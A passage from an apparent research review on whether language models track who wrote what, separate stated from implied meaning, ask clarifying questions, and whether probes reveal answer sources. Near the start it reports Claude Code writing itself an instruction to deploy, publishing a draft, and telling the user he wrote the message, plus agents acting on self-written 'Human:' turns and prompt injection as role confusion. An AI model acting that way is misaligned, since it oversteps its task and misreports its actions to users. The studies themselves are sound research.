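Some models may also have lost part of the conversation. Ranjan and colleagues ran them with a program called Ollama and left the context length at its default. Ollama's *Context length* page lists defaults from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on the computer's graphics memory, and Ollama's *FAQ* for an older version gives 2,048. With the shorter defaults, the earliest pairs could have dropped out of the context before the questions began, especially in long runs with feedback. If the other models ran with similar settings, Llama 3.3's good scores suggest that lost context isn't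 the whole explanation.

Role labels help only if they are correct and the model relies on them. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* describes a case in which Anthropic's coding assistant found five typos in a draft article, then wrote to itself, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft, and when the user asked about this, it said he had written the message. Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, suspected that the software around the model had labelled the model's message as the user's. In that case, the model would have read the transcript correctly and still been wrong. Other people then reported similar mix-ups in other interfaces, often near the limit of the context window, which makes a single labelling bug a less likely explanation. Young describes Claude Code writing messages to itself that began with "Human:"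 and then acting on them. These anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurs. In experiments, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that models' internal representations of who is speaking follow the style of a text more than its label, which suggests that correct labels may not be enough.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue from there. This is called *prefilling*, and the resulting text is labeled as the model's even though the model did not write it. A model that can distinguish prefilled text from its own must be using something other than the label.

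Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could tell when an answer attributed to them was not their own in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He showed the models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

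A model could reach that verdict by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. It could also use its internal states from before the reply, which already contain a prediction of the next word. To distinguish these explanations, Lindsey recorded the model's internal activity when it was about to discuss bread, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the difference to its activity while it read the sentence. The text stayed the same, so a model that only reread it should still have rejected "bread" as unintended. Instead, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for using it.

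Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Planting an unrelated word, or planting the right word after the prefilled reply, did not have the same effect, so the model was apparently checking the reply against what it had been about to produce. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models. The experiment used very few prompts and an intervention that never occurs in normal use. It also shows that such a check can fail, because a model that identifies its own words by whether they fit its earlier state will accept as its own any inserted word that fits, much as people mistake a vivid inference for something they heard.

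Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar check in an openly available model, Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, began its answer with "Haggis is", and then asked whether someone had prefilled the answer. The model usually detected this. They then replaced its stored internal states for the user's question with those from a different question, "Describe haggis". In five topics where detection had worked reliably, the probability of the answer "prefilled" started between 0.56 and 0.99. After the swap, it fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer. The model therefore seems to compare the answer with the question's stored states only when it has to report on the prefill, rather than keep a running record of who wrote what.

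Newer models can also detect longer insertions, but not reliably. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbusters, and kept only the questions a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text in the model's turn that favoured the other option. When they asked about it afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, with no false alarms. With stronger prompting, it identified 95% of one type. Warning models beforehand also increased detection, but it led to false alarms, so part of the increase came from a greater tendency to deny having written text, whether or not it was inserted.

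Models' behaviour often did not match their reports. When Wang and colleagues invented an entire earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but still claimed the invented reply as its own in 28% of cases. Models also seldom mentioned altered messages without prompting. In a separate test on 2,772 items, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever remarked on a replaced message when the researchers just asked models to continue the conversation.

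### Recognising their own text

Other researchers show a model a finished text and ask whether the model wrote it. The model has no earlier conversation to consult, so *AwarenessBench* (2026) describes the task as attributing authorship without memory, using statistical regularities in the text. In its version, a model has to tell its own continuation of a short passage from a human's.

Findings conflict on whether models can recognise their own writing. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) summarises three studies in which they did, including one in which researchers made a small Llama model claim or deny authorship by changing its internal activity. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found almost no such ability. The researchers had ten models write 100 texts each at two lengths, then asked every model which of the ten had written each text. The models were right 10%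 to 11% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. The models attributed at least 94% of the texts to GPT or Claude models, which had written 40%, and their explanations often linked good writing with those two families.

The same study also asked models "did you write this?", and a bias toward yes or no affects the results as much as it did in the delayed word test. A model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. Average accuracy was 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones, but these scores mostly reflect how often a model said yes. In one explanation, GPT-5 leaned toward no on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. A model that answers this way could have some ability to recognise its own text without ever showing it in its answers.

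Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the conflict. A model can more easily tell its own text from a human's than pick a text's author from ten models, many of which write alike. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found a form of recognition that questions about authorship would not reveal. They measured a model's uncertainty about the next token, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability it gives to each possible token. Each of the five models compared had lower uncertainty while reading its own text than while reading any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, and it appeared only after post-training. Swapping the part of the internal states that tracked this uncertainty did not change the model's explicit reports about prefills. Recognizing its own text and reporting who wrote it therefore seem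 to depend on separate mechanisms in the model.

When models claim or deny authorship, they often rely on superficial cues. Wang and colleagues tested this on transcripts of programming tasks. GPT-5.2 and a Gemini model were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied making nearly all of the attempts, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 did well on these transcripts but was near chance on ordinary chats, and it sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added to GPT-5.2's messages. Such cues can't distinguish what a user told the model from what the model assumed once the model has written both into the same summary, in the same style and format.

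## Whether models separate what an instruction says from what it implies

A reader can know who wrote a message without knowing which claims it states. In the first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies, "I have to work." Alan learns that she isn't going, though she never says so. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this kind of implied meaning an *implicature*.

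Grice's test for an implied meaning is whether the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. Barb can cancel the implication that she will miss the party by adding "But I might be able to leave early". She can't add "but I don't have to work", because she has just said that she does. The "but" test from the false-memory experiments relies on the same idea. Context can also cancel an implied meaning. "Some athletes smoke" normally implies that not all of them do, but when Gina says it in reply to someone who asked whether all athletes smoke, it implies that she doesn't know.

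A speaker's statement is a told claim, and what she implies is nearly always an assumed one. But an implication that follows from the statement is a deduced claim, as when someone answers "Is Tom 65 or blind?" with "Tom is 65" and so implies that he is one or the other. Implicatures also differ from the guess about why Dana left the Prado, because a speaker means them. Barb would be misleading Alan if she were going to the party after all, whereas the writer of the note may have had no view about Dana's reasons. So a model that infers an implicature has interpreted the speaker correctly. It makes an error if it reports the implied part as stated, or still treats it as true after the speaker has withdrawn it.

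### Dropping an implied meaning

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models withdraw an implied belief, using 271 short items. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family golfs near home, and later adds that the house is taking up their time. The model judges whether the implied belief is true before and after the second remark. It passes if it judges the belief probably true at first and then assigns it a lower probability, however small the drop. The researchers compared the models with people who rated the same beliefs on a seven-point scale.

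| Items | Step | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed exchanges | Recognise the implied belief | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Constructed exchanges | Recognise it, then lower it | 90% | 76% (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |
| Real phone conversations | Recognise the implied belief | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Real phone conversations | Recognise it, then lower it | 72% | 40% (Qwen 3 32B Thinking) |

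Models matched people at inferring "not all" from "some", but a control experiment undermines that result. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got all of these items right even when the researchers removed the sentence that was supposed to imply the belief. The models evidently treated "not all" as plausible regardless of what the speaker had said.

GPT-5.4 kept its verdict in 96% of the real conversations when the added remark was irrelevant, but it updated correctly in only 32% when the remark should have weakened or strengthened the belief. The 32% may understate how often the model updates, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues estimated its probabilities from ten sampled answers. If GPT-5.4 had already affirmed a belief in all ten, the estimate could not rise any further.

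Longer reasoning changes how models read implications, but it doesn't clearly help them separate what was said from what was implied. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play, and varied only how long each model could think. In 30 of 40 open models, thinking made the implied reading of "some" or "or" less common. For "some", the drop was 51 percentage points in Qwen3-32B, and 21 points in GPT-5 between its lowest and highest effort settings. In two DeepSeek-V4 models, thinking made the implied reading more common.

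The shift happened partway through the reasoning. When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 128 tokens of thought, it chose the implied reading of "some" 37 points more often than with no thinking, but after 1,024 tokens it chose that reading 22 points less often. The model apparently reached the ordinary reading first and then reasoned its way to rejecting it. But the question was about what the speaker believes, and most listeners would say she thinks some boys aren't playing. A model that separated what she believes from what she said would answer that she believes this but didn't say it. Thinking seems to have pushed the models toward answering a question about her beliefs as if it were about her words.

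### The block-building test

In these tests, models give judgements. *When Contextual Inference Fails* also tests what models do, using a benchmark called Build What I Mean. A model receives written instructions for building structures from coloured blocks on a nine-by-nine grid and replies with coordinates. The two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, each give 20 instructions, of which eight are complete, six leave out a colour and six leave out the number of blocks.

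The natural way to fill such a gap is to assume that the missing colour or height matches the structure just described. This assumption is always right for Pia, but for Lisa it is right in only four of the 12 incomplete instructions. Nobody tells the model about this difference, but it receives the intended structure after every attempt, so it can learn whose omissions are safe to fill this way.

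Suppose the speaker asks for a stack of three blue blocks and then for two blocks to the left of it. The second stack has no stated colour. The model can build it in blue, or it can first ask one question, which always gets a correct answer. A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and a question costs 5. If p is the probability that blue is right, the expected scores are:

- building without asking: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
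- asking first, then building correctly: 10 − 5 = 5

Asking is better than guessing when p, the chance that a guess is right, is below 0.75, because then 5 > 20p − 10. With Pia, p is 1, so building without asking earns 10 points and asking first earns only 5. With Lisa, p is about one third, so guessing loses 3.3 points on average and asking earns 5. A builder that knew both speakers would therefore ask Lisa about every omission and never ask Pia.

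The table compares the three models with three fixed strategies over a session of 40 instructions. The points for the fixed strategies are calculated as if every build were flawless. The models' points are calculated from their accuracy and the number of questions they asked.

| Builder | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks, always assumes a match | 0 | 0 | 80% | 240 |
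| Asks about every omission | 12 | 12 | 100% | 280 |
| Asks only Lisa | 0 | 12 | 100% | 340 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% | 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% | 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% | 225 |

All three models did worse than a builder that never asks and always assumes a match. Poor use of questions explains only part of this. Gemini asked about nearly every omission and still got about six structures per session wrong, so it must have made mistakes even when it had all the information. The experiment was also small. The reported total of 168 questions implies four sessions per model. Across those sessions, Claude asked Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34, a difference too small to show that it treated them differently.

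A separate experiment, with 30 sessions per model, shows that the models could tell the speakers apart. Instead of asking questions, the models rated their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. On complete instructions, their average ratings were above 3.85 and did not depend on the speaker. On incomplete ones, ratings were lower for Lisa than for Pia, by 0.6 points in GPT-5.1, 0.28 in Gemini and 0.1 in Claude. The models thus stayed confident in what Lisa stated but became less confident, to different degrees, in what they had inferred from it, as expected of a system that separates what it is told from what it assumes.

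GPT-5.1's ratings reflected the difference most strongly, but it asked one question in four sessions. However, the two experiments were separate conversations, and the request for a rating may have prompted the model to assess its uncertainty. Nothing in the question-asking version prompted this.

In the confidence experiment, GPT-5.1 and Gemini also responded to Lisa by guessing. When a match was unlikely, GPT-5.1 still assumed one in 79% of cases, Gemini in 70% and Claude in 92%. Guessing a different colour was a poor response, because when Lisa's missing colour did not match, it was one of four others. If those were equally common, each had a one in six chance of being right, against one in three for a match. Guessing a different height was less risky, because when the height did not match, the intended stack was always one block taller or shorter.

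The models' comments at the end of a session may reveal more than their scores. All three wrote that Lisa left out more information, although she and Pia had left out the same amount. Claude described Pia as more consistent about specifying colours, and GPT-5.1 called her instructions more explicit. When their guesses had turned out right, the models seem to have described the instructions as if the missing details had been there. This is close to an inference-as-fact error, and it happened with every instruction still in the context. These are sample answers, though, so they don't show how often it happens.

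### How people did

*The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) describes in detail the experiment behind the human results. Eighty people built the structures on screen, rated their confidence and could type a question if an instruction seemed unclear. When instructions were incomplete, their confidence rose over time with the reliable speaker and fell with the unreliable one. The speaker made no difference when instructions were complete. Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, found the same pattern among 96 people who played a game of picking out coloured shapes.

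People also asked the unreliable speaker more questions, 297 against 220, and *When Contextual Inference Fails* presents this as a sensitivity that the models lacked. The comparison is loose because the participants knew that nobody would answer, lost nothing by asking, and had to build the structure anyway. Their questions recorded doubt, but they never had to decide whether an answer was worth what they would give up to get it, a decision the models handled badly.

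The gap between people and models is also smaller than it first seems. Half of the participants asked nothing. The other half averaged 7.4 questions to the unreliable speaker and 5.5 to the reliable one, so they also asked many unnecessary questions. Claude's averages were 9.5 and 8.5. People could also learn the difference between the speakers more easily, because they committed to a guess every time and then saw when it was wrong. A model that asks first gets the right answer before it builds, so it learns about the speaker only if it compares that answer with the guess it would have made.

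### Noticing that something is missing

Other tests examine whether models notice gaps less obvious than a missing colour. *QuestBench* (2025) treats a reasoning problem as a set of variables and constraints, and leaves out one fact needed to determine the answer. The model picks from a list which variable to ask about. Models struggled with this even though the format made it clear that something was missing.

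*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) gave reasoning models mathematics problems that lacked a premise or a goal. The models asked for the missing information in about 25% of cases, and in about 50% when the prompt explicitly told them to ask. They asked less often on harder problems. When they did ask, their questions usually targeted the gap, so the main difficulty on these problems was deciding to ask.

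The most detailed evidence about coding comes from *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o wrote shorter versions of 500 real software problems that left out important details. An agent received either the full or the short version of a problem, with one of three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. The agent should ask questions about the short versions but not the full ones, so d′ can measure how well it tells them apart. The d′ values here are calculated from the published error rates.

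| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 56% | 8% | 1.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 82% | 3% | 2.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Moderate | 91% | 24% | 2.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Strong | 90% | 36% | 1.64 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Neutral | 69% | 30% | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | Strong | 6% | 4% | 0.20 |
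| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 43% | 46% | −0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 94% | 93% | 0.08 |

Strong encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, but no better at telling when it needed to. The same wording did make Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling. So a prompt can change more than how readily a model asks, but only in some models. Qwen 3 Coder, which solves fully specified problems about as well as Sonnet 4, never asked under any of the three prompts.

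These scores may overstate the models' ability, because the short versions lacked the full versions' code snippets and error messages and so looked different. Real users who leave out something important often still include such details.

Agents did better when they asked questions. In another part of the study, the prompt required them to question a simulated user who had the full description. Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its success rate on the fully described problems, while Llama reached 54% of its own. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions per problem as Qwen did from six.

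When Qwen couldn't ask the user, it sometimes filled gaps in the instructions with knowledge from its training. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that correct assumptions inflated its score. A test that checks only whether the code works can't distinguish an agent that knew what the user wanted from one that guessed correctly.

These coding models are old, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. *CONTRA* (2026), which tested agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary questions. Its own method searches widely for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With the same limit of five questions, it balanced missed and needless questions better for every agent tested. *ClarEval* (2026) adds scripted conversations in which the user's replies may be partial or introduce new ambiguities,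 so one good opening question isn't enough.

### When an assumption should be voiced

One could reply that users often want a model to fill gaps silently. People leave things out because they expect the listener to supply them, and an assistant that asks about every omission would be exhausting. Pia's instructions support this, since each question to her takes away half of what a correct structure earns.

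How far the reply holds depends on the stakes. Let G be the gain from a correct result, L the loss from a wrong one and c the cost of a question. The calculation for the blue blocks then generalises, and asking is better when

p < 1 − c / (G + L)

With the benchmark's scores, the threshold is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. If the penalty for a mistake were 100 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to about 0.95. A model that is 90% sure what the user meant should therefore go ahead with a toy tower but check before deleting a folder.

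It also matters whether the user cares how the model fills the gap. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts an agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has an unstated preference. Someone who asks for a pen will take any pen, but someone who asks for a hotel near the Prado almost certainly has a budget.

Some evidence suggests that users welcome questions about vague requests. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) compared ordinary assistants with a coding assistant that detected vague requests and asked about them, and people in its user studies strongly preferred the one that asked. The result doesn't show that people would tolerate questions when a request is already clear.

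In Build What I Mean, a model must either ask or guess, but in ordinary use it can also guess and state its assumption. A note such as "You didn't give a colour, so I used blue" takes a second to read and doesn't delay the work. Such a note is most useful when a different reading would have changed the result and the user can't see which reading the model chose. For example, a sales total doesn't show whether the model subtracted refunds. If the action is hard to undo, the model should ask first, because stating the assumption afterwards would be too late.

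The case for silent gap-filling applies to what a model does, but not to how it describes what it did. A model that builds the second stack in blue without comment has made a reasonable assumption. If it adds "I used blue, as you asked", it has made an inference-as-fact error. Saying "as you asked" doesn't help the user, since "I used blue" is shorter and true.

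## Whether a model's internal activity shows where an answer came from

If a model writes "I used blue, as you asked", the user can check the request and see that it never mentioned blue. But if a document says that the Prado is in Madrid and the model repeats this, the user can't check the source in the same way, because the model would write the same words whether it copied the sentence or remembered the fact from training. Researchers have therefore looked for the source in the model's internal activity. Nearly all of this work compares claims the model was told with claims it recalled.

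### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers need answers whose source they already know. They might run a model on a thousand prompts where it has to read the answer in the context and a thousand where it has to remember it. Each time, they record the model's internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, at a chosen layer and token. They then fit a linear classifier:

p = σ(w · h + b)

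Here h is the recorded state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability p that the model recalled the answer. We fit the classifier by choosing w and b so that p is high for the recalled answers and low for the others. With thousands of weights, the classifier can fit almost any training set, so only its score on new prompts is informative.

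A good score shows that a simple formula can recover the source from the model's state. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or could report it. The score may also depend on the wording of the prompt instead of the source, because the state reflects both. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in probes that predict whether an answer is correct. If the test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper therefore compares each probe with a classifier that sees only features of the prompt, such as its year, subject and length, and counts only the probe's improvement over that classifier as evidence about the model. Most probing studies omit this control, according to the paper.

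The text of the answer can also reveal what a probe is meant to detect. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes when models wrote ordinary answers. The paper also uses a task without such clues, in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. On short paths, where the model could partly work out the answer, the probe was clearly ahead, scoring 0.70 against 0.59 for the model's own output (0.5 is chance). On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the probe had no clear lead, scoring 0.58 against 0.54.

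A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites experiments on 72 combinations of task and model. In five, researchers could steer the model's output with an internal vector even though a probe and two other methods had failed to decode the answer.

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to disturb that information and see whether the answers change. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) scrambled a part of Qwen3-8B's internal state that has little direct effect on the choice of the next word. The model then followed the context much less often when the context conflicted with what it had learned, but its recall of facts stayed largely intact. Scrambling a different part of the state in layers 16 to 19 damaged both abilities. Some of the activity this model needs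 to use context is therefore separate from what it needs to recall facts.

### Read or remembered: the AttriWiki probes

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet and colleagues (2024) gave a model a false statement that contradicted what it had learned about a subject, then asked about that subject. They could tell which source the model had used by whether it repeated the statement from the context or gave the answer it had learned. Activity in the middle layers best predicted which source it would use.

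These prompts all forced the model to resolve a contradiction, so the probe may have detected how the model resolved it rather than where the answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided contradictions by making only one source available at a time. They built their dataset, AttriWiki, from 20,000 Wikipedia pages:

1. GPT-4o mini picks up to three names from a passage, such as Mary Shelley from one about *Frankenstein*.
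2. Three prompts test whether the target model can supply the name without seeing it. One is a dialogue in which a speaker has forgotten the name, one is a direct question, and one is the passage cut off just before the name.
3. If the model succeeds on any prompt, GPT-4o mini removes every mention of the name from the passage, so the model has to recall it.
4. If the model fails on all three, the name stays in the passage and GPT-4o mini removes a different one. Both kinds of passage have then gone through the same editing.
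5. The model completes a cue at the end of the passage, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named".

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The two kinds of passage still differ somewhat, because well-known names tend to appear in different contexts from obscure ones. Brink and colleagues therefore also trained classifiers on the passages alone. The table gives macro-F1, a score averaged over the two kinds of answer. It was close to the share of examples classified correctly.

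| Classifier input | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage text only, better of two classifiers | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Final layer, first token of the answer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All layers, first token of the answer | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| All layers, last token of the name | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

The probes in the last two rows learned how much weight to give each layer, and they put almost all of it on layers 10 to 24. At the first token of the answer, the weight peaked at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, 19 of 32 in Mistral and 21 of 28 in Qwen. The state just before the final output therefore indicated the source less well than states several layers earlier.

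Without retraining, the probes were also right on 92% to nearly 100% of questions from SQuAD, an existing dataset where each question comes with a passage that the model needed, and on 96% to nearly 100% of those from WebQuestions, an existing dataset without passages. But a probe that detected only whether the prompt included a passage would score 100% on both. To test for this, Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random paragraphs, and the probe still classified 92% of the answers as recalled.

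When the unrelated paragraph happened to contain the words of the answer, the linear probe's accuracy for Llama fell to 72%. The accuracy of a small neural network, which had scored slightly higher than the probe on AttriWiki, fell to 54%. These classifiers therefore seem to be partly detecting that the answer appears somewhere in the prompt. The same may be true when a model knows the answer and also has a relevant passage. The probe classified 87% of those answers as coming from the context, but nobody knows which source the model used.

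On prompts like those used in 2024, where context and memory conflict, the AttriWiki probes scored between 0.77 and 0.81, and the best versions of the earlier probe scored between 0.64 and 0.76. The AttriWiki probes were trained without such conflicts, so their scores show that they transfer well. Some of their lead may come from combining all layers and using the first token of the answer instead of the last token of the prompt.

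Brink and colleagues also tested whether models make more errors when they use the wrong source. When a model knew the answer but the probe indicated that it had relied on an irrelevant paragraph, errors were up to 70% more likely than when the probe indicated memory. When the model needed the paragraph but the probe indicated memory, errors were about 30% more likely than when it indicated the paragraph. These are relative increases, so a 70% increase would raise an error rate from 20% to 34%. They don't show that using the wrong source caused the errors, because a hard question could make a model more likely both to use the wrong source and to answer incorrectly. Models also gave many wrong answers when they used the right source.

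### Comparing a model with and without the document

In ordinary use, a model can often get the same information from its context or from memory, because a document that a search tool retrieves may also have been in its training data. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that the output then can't show which source the model used. If a model has memorised a museum's web page and a user supplies the same page, the answer will match the page whichever source the model relies on. The difference matters once the museum changes its hours, because a model that relies on memory will keep giving the old ones.

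Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, borrows its name and its logic from psychologists' work on reality monitoring in people. It runs the model on the same prompt with and without the document and compares the internal states. For each of 10 to 23 layers, depending on the model, it reduces the difference to one number:

LTS = (h_c − h_0) · v

LTS stands for latent trajectory shift. The states at the last token are h_c with the document and h_0 without it, and v is the direction in which such differences vary most. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

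Yu and colleagues used internal measurements from nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen to test whether short Wikipedia passages, 250 in all, were in the models' training data. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random passage from the training data above a random one from outside it, so 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.71 for a Llama model to 0.95 for a Qwen model. Methods based on how predictable the passage was to the model scored only 0.55 to 0.60. Comparing only the outputs with and without the document scored about 0.58 on average, and adding that comparison to the internal measurements made almost no difference.

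Yu and colleagues stress that even a perfect score would not show where an answer came from. A model can still read a document it has seen before, and it can answer from memory when a new document covers familiar facts. They also found that adding noise to blocks of layers made their classifier less accurate. This helps locate the signal but doesn't show that the model's answers depend on it.

It is also uncertain whether the method detects training data. The passages labeled as seen came from Wikipedia before March 2017, and those labeled as unseen came from after February 2018. The models all date from 2024, so they had probably trained on many of the later pages too. The classifier may partly be separating older text from newer text, much as a correctness probe can rely on whether a question mentions 2025. When Yu and colleagues matched the passages by topic, the scores of three models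 changed by no more than 0.06, but matching by topic doesn't remove differences in date.

On MIMIR, another set of Wikipedia passages, the method scored 0.48 to 0.55, which is about chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the two groups of passages having different origins. This is odd, since different origins would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. The models may instead have trained on both groups.

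### Whether a model can monitor its own state

In all of these studies, researchers examine the model's state from outside. When models themselves are asked who wrote a word, they often fail if the answer takes some looking up. Still, two recent lines of work concluded that models can monitor their own internal activity. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) repeated parts of this work with stricter controls in *Can LLMs Introspect?*.

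In the earlier of these, Ji-An and colleagues used short first-person sentences, some describing ethical violations, such as a parent telling a crying baby that they hated her. They trained a probe to detect violations from the model's internal state and sorted the sentences into two groups by the probe's output. They showed the model some sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, and they took this as evidence that it could monitor its own activity.

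But the groups largely followed the meaning of the sentences, so the model could have succeeded by working out that one label went with bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the violation labels before training the probe. The new probe still sorted sentences by a definite property of the model's internal state, but one unrelated to ethics. A model that was monitoring its state should still have been able to learn the labels from examples, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

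This weakens the original claim because the original task could be done without any monitoring. If the label is easy to predict from the text without running the model, a model that predicts it may only be reading the text. The test is whether prediction is easy, not just possible, because the text determines the model's state, so everything in the state is in some sense also in the text.

The control is demanding, however, because shuffling the labels produces an arbitrary property that the model may never use. A model that fails to report that property may still be able to monitor something it does use, such as whether it is relying on context or memory.

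The other experiment they re-examined is closer to that question. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the remembered answer, Paris, and the supplied answer, Rome, were present across the model's layers, and sorted each measurement into one of three levels. Given 30 examples, the model had to predict the level for new cases. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same task but gave it only the initial representations of two names, "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt or any later processing.

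| Correct predictions | Llama 3 70B, remembered answer | Llama 3 70B, supplied answer | Gemma 3 27B, remembered answer | Gemma 3 27B, supplied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common level | 42% | 57% | 42% | 57% |
| The model | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier with two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the classifier learned from 450 examples. It still shows that two names contain enough information for a classifier to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier picks up how common the names are, since facts about familiar things are harder to override in a model.

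A model could use the same shortcut when a user asks about its sources. If asked whether it read or remembered that the Prado is in Madrid, it might answer "remembered" because the Prado is famous. That answer would often be right, but the model would also give it after reading the fact in the user's document.

Singh and colleagues also revisited another of Lindsey's experiments, in which Claude models sometimes detected a concept he had planted in their internal activity. They could not test Claude, but they got a similar result with Llama 3.1 70B. However, Llama also reported a planted thought when the researchers had only written in the prompt that it was obsessed with some subject. When three models were asked whether their prompt, their internal activity or neither had been changed, none reliably distinguished the two kinds of change. The models may have detected only that something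 was unusual.

Singh and colleagues would require more than better controls before calling a model's report introspection. A model uses its internal states for every task, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. They reserve the term for a second process that represents the original process and can fail separately, for example by attaching the wrong confidence to a right answer. Users may not need introspection in this sense, since a report about sources is useful if it is reliably accurate, however the model produces it. But a report based on how famous a fact is will fail in predictable cases, so a test should include obscure facts that the model remembers and famous ones that it had to read.

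### Training a model not to recall

Developers could try to prevent recalled claims instead of detecting them. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in a model's training text with placeholders, so that "Barack Obama was born in" became "Person74 was born in". The same name always got the same placeholder within a document, so the model could follow a person through one text but couldn't collect facts about them from many. When someone uses the model, software replaces the names in the question and the evidence in the same way, then restores them in the answer.

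They trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether their training text kept its names. The table shows one pair with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. All figures are out of 100.

| Measure | Names kept | Names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from memory (LAMA) | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| Facts with evidence supplied (LAMA) | 36.6 | 42.4 |
| Questions with retrieved passages (Natural Questions) | 35.7 | 44.9 |
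| Declined to answer, same questions | 11 | 19 |
| Unsupported answers with a search tool (Natural Questions) | 21.5 | 13.2 |

The model without names used evidence better and declined to answer more often, but it lost almost all of its factual memory. It therefore depends on good evidence, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary model may do better when a search finds nothing useful. Developers also can't easily convert an existing model into one like this. When Cohen and colleagues continued training an ordinary model on text without names, its average score on facts from memory fell only from 34.1 to 28.5, compared with 2.9 for a model trained that way from the start.

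The model was also worse at predicting text, with a final evaluation loss of 2.26 compared with 0.95. Part of that gap arises because the text after "Person74" is harder to predict than the text after "Barack Obama". The largest training run used 20 billion tokens, and nobody knows whether the benefits would hold with trillions. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned the models separately for each test, so the results are weak evidence of how a general assistant would perform.

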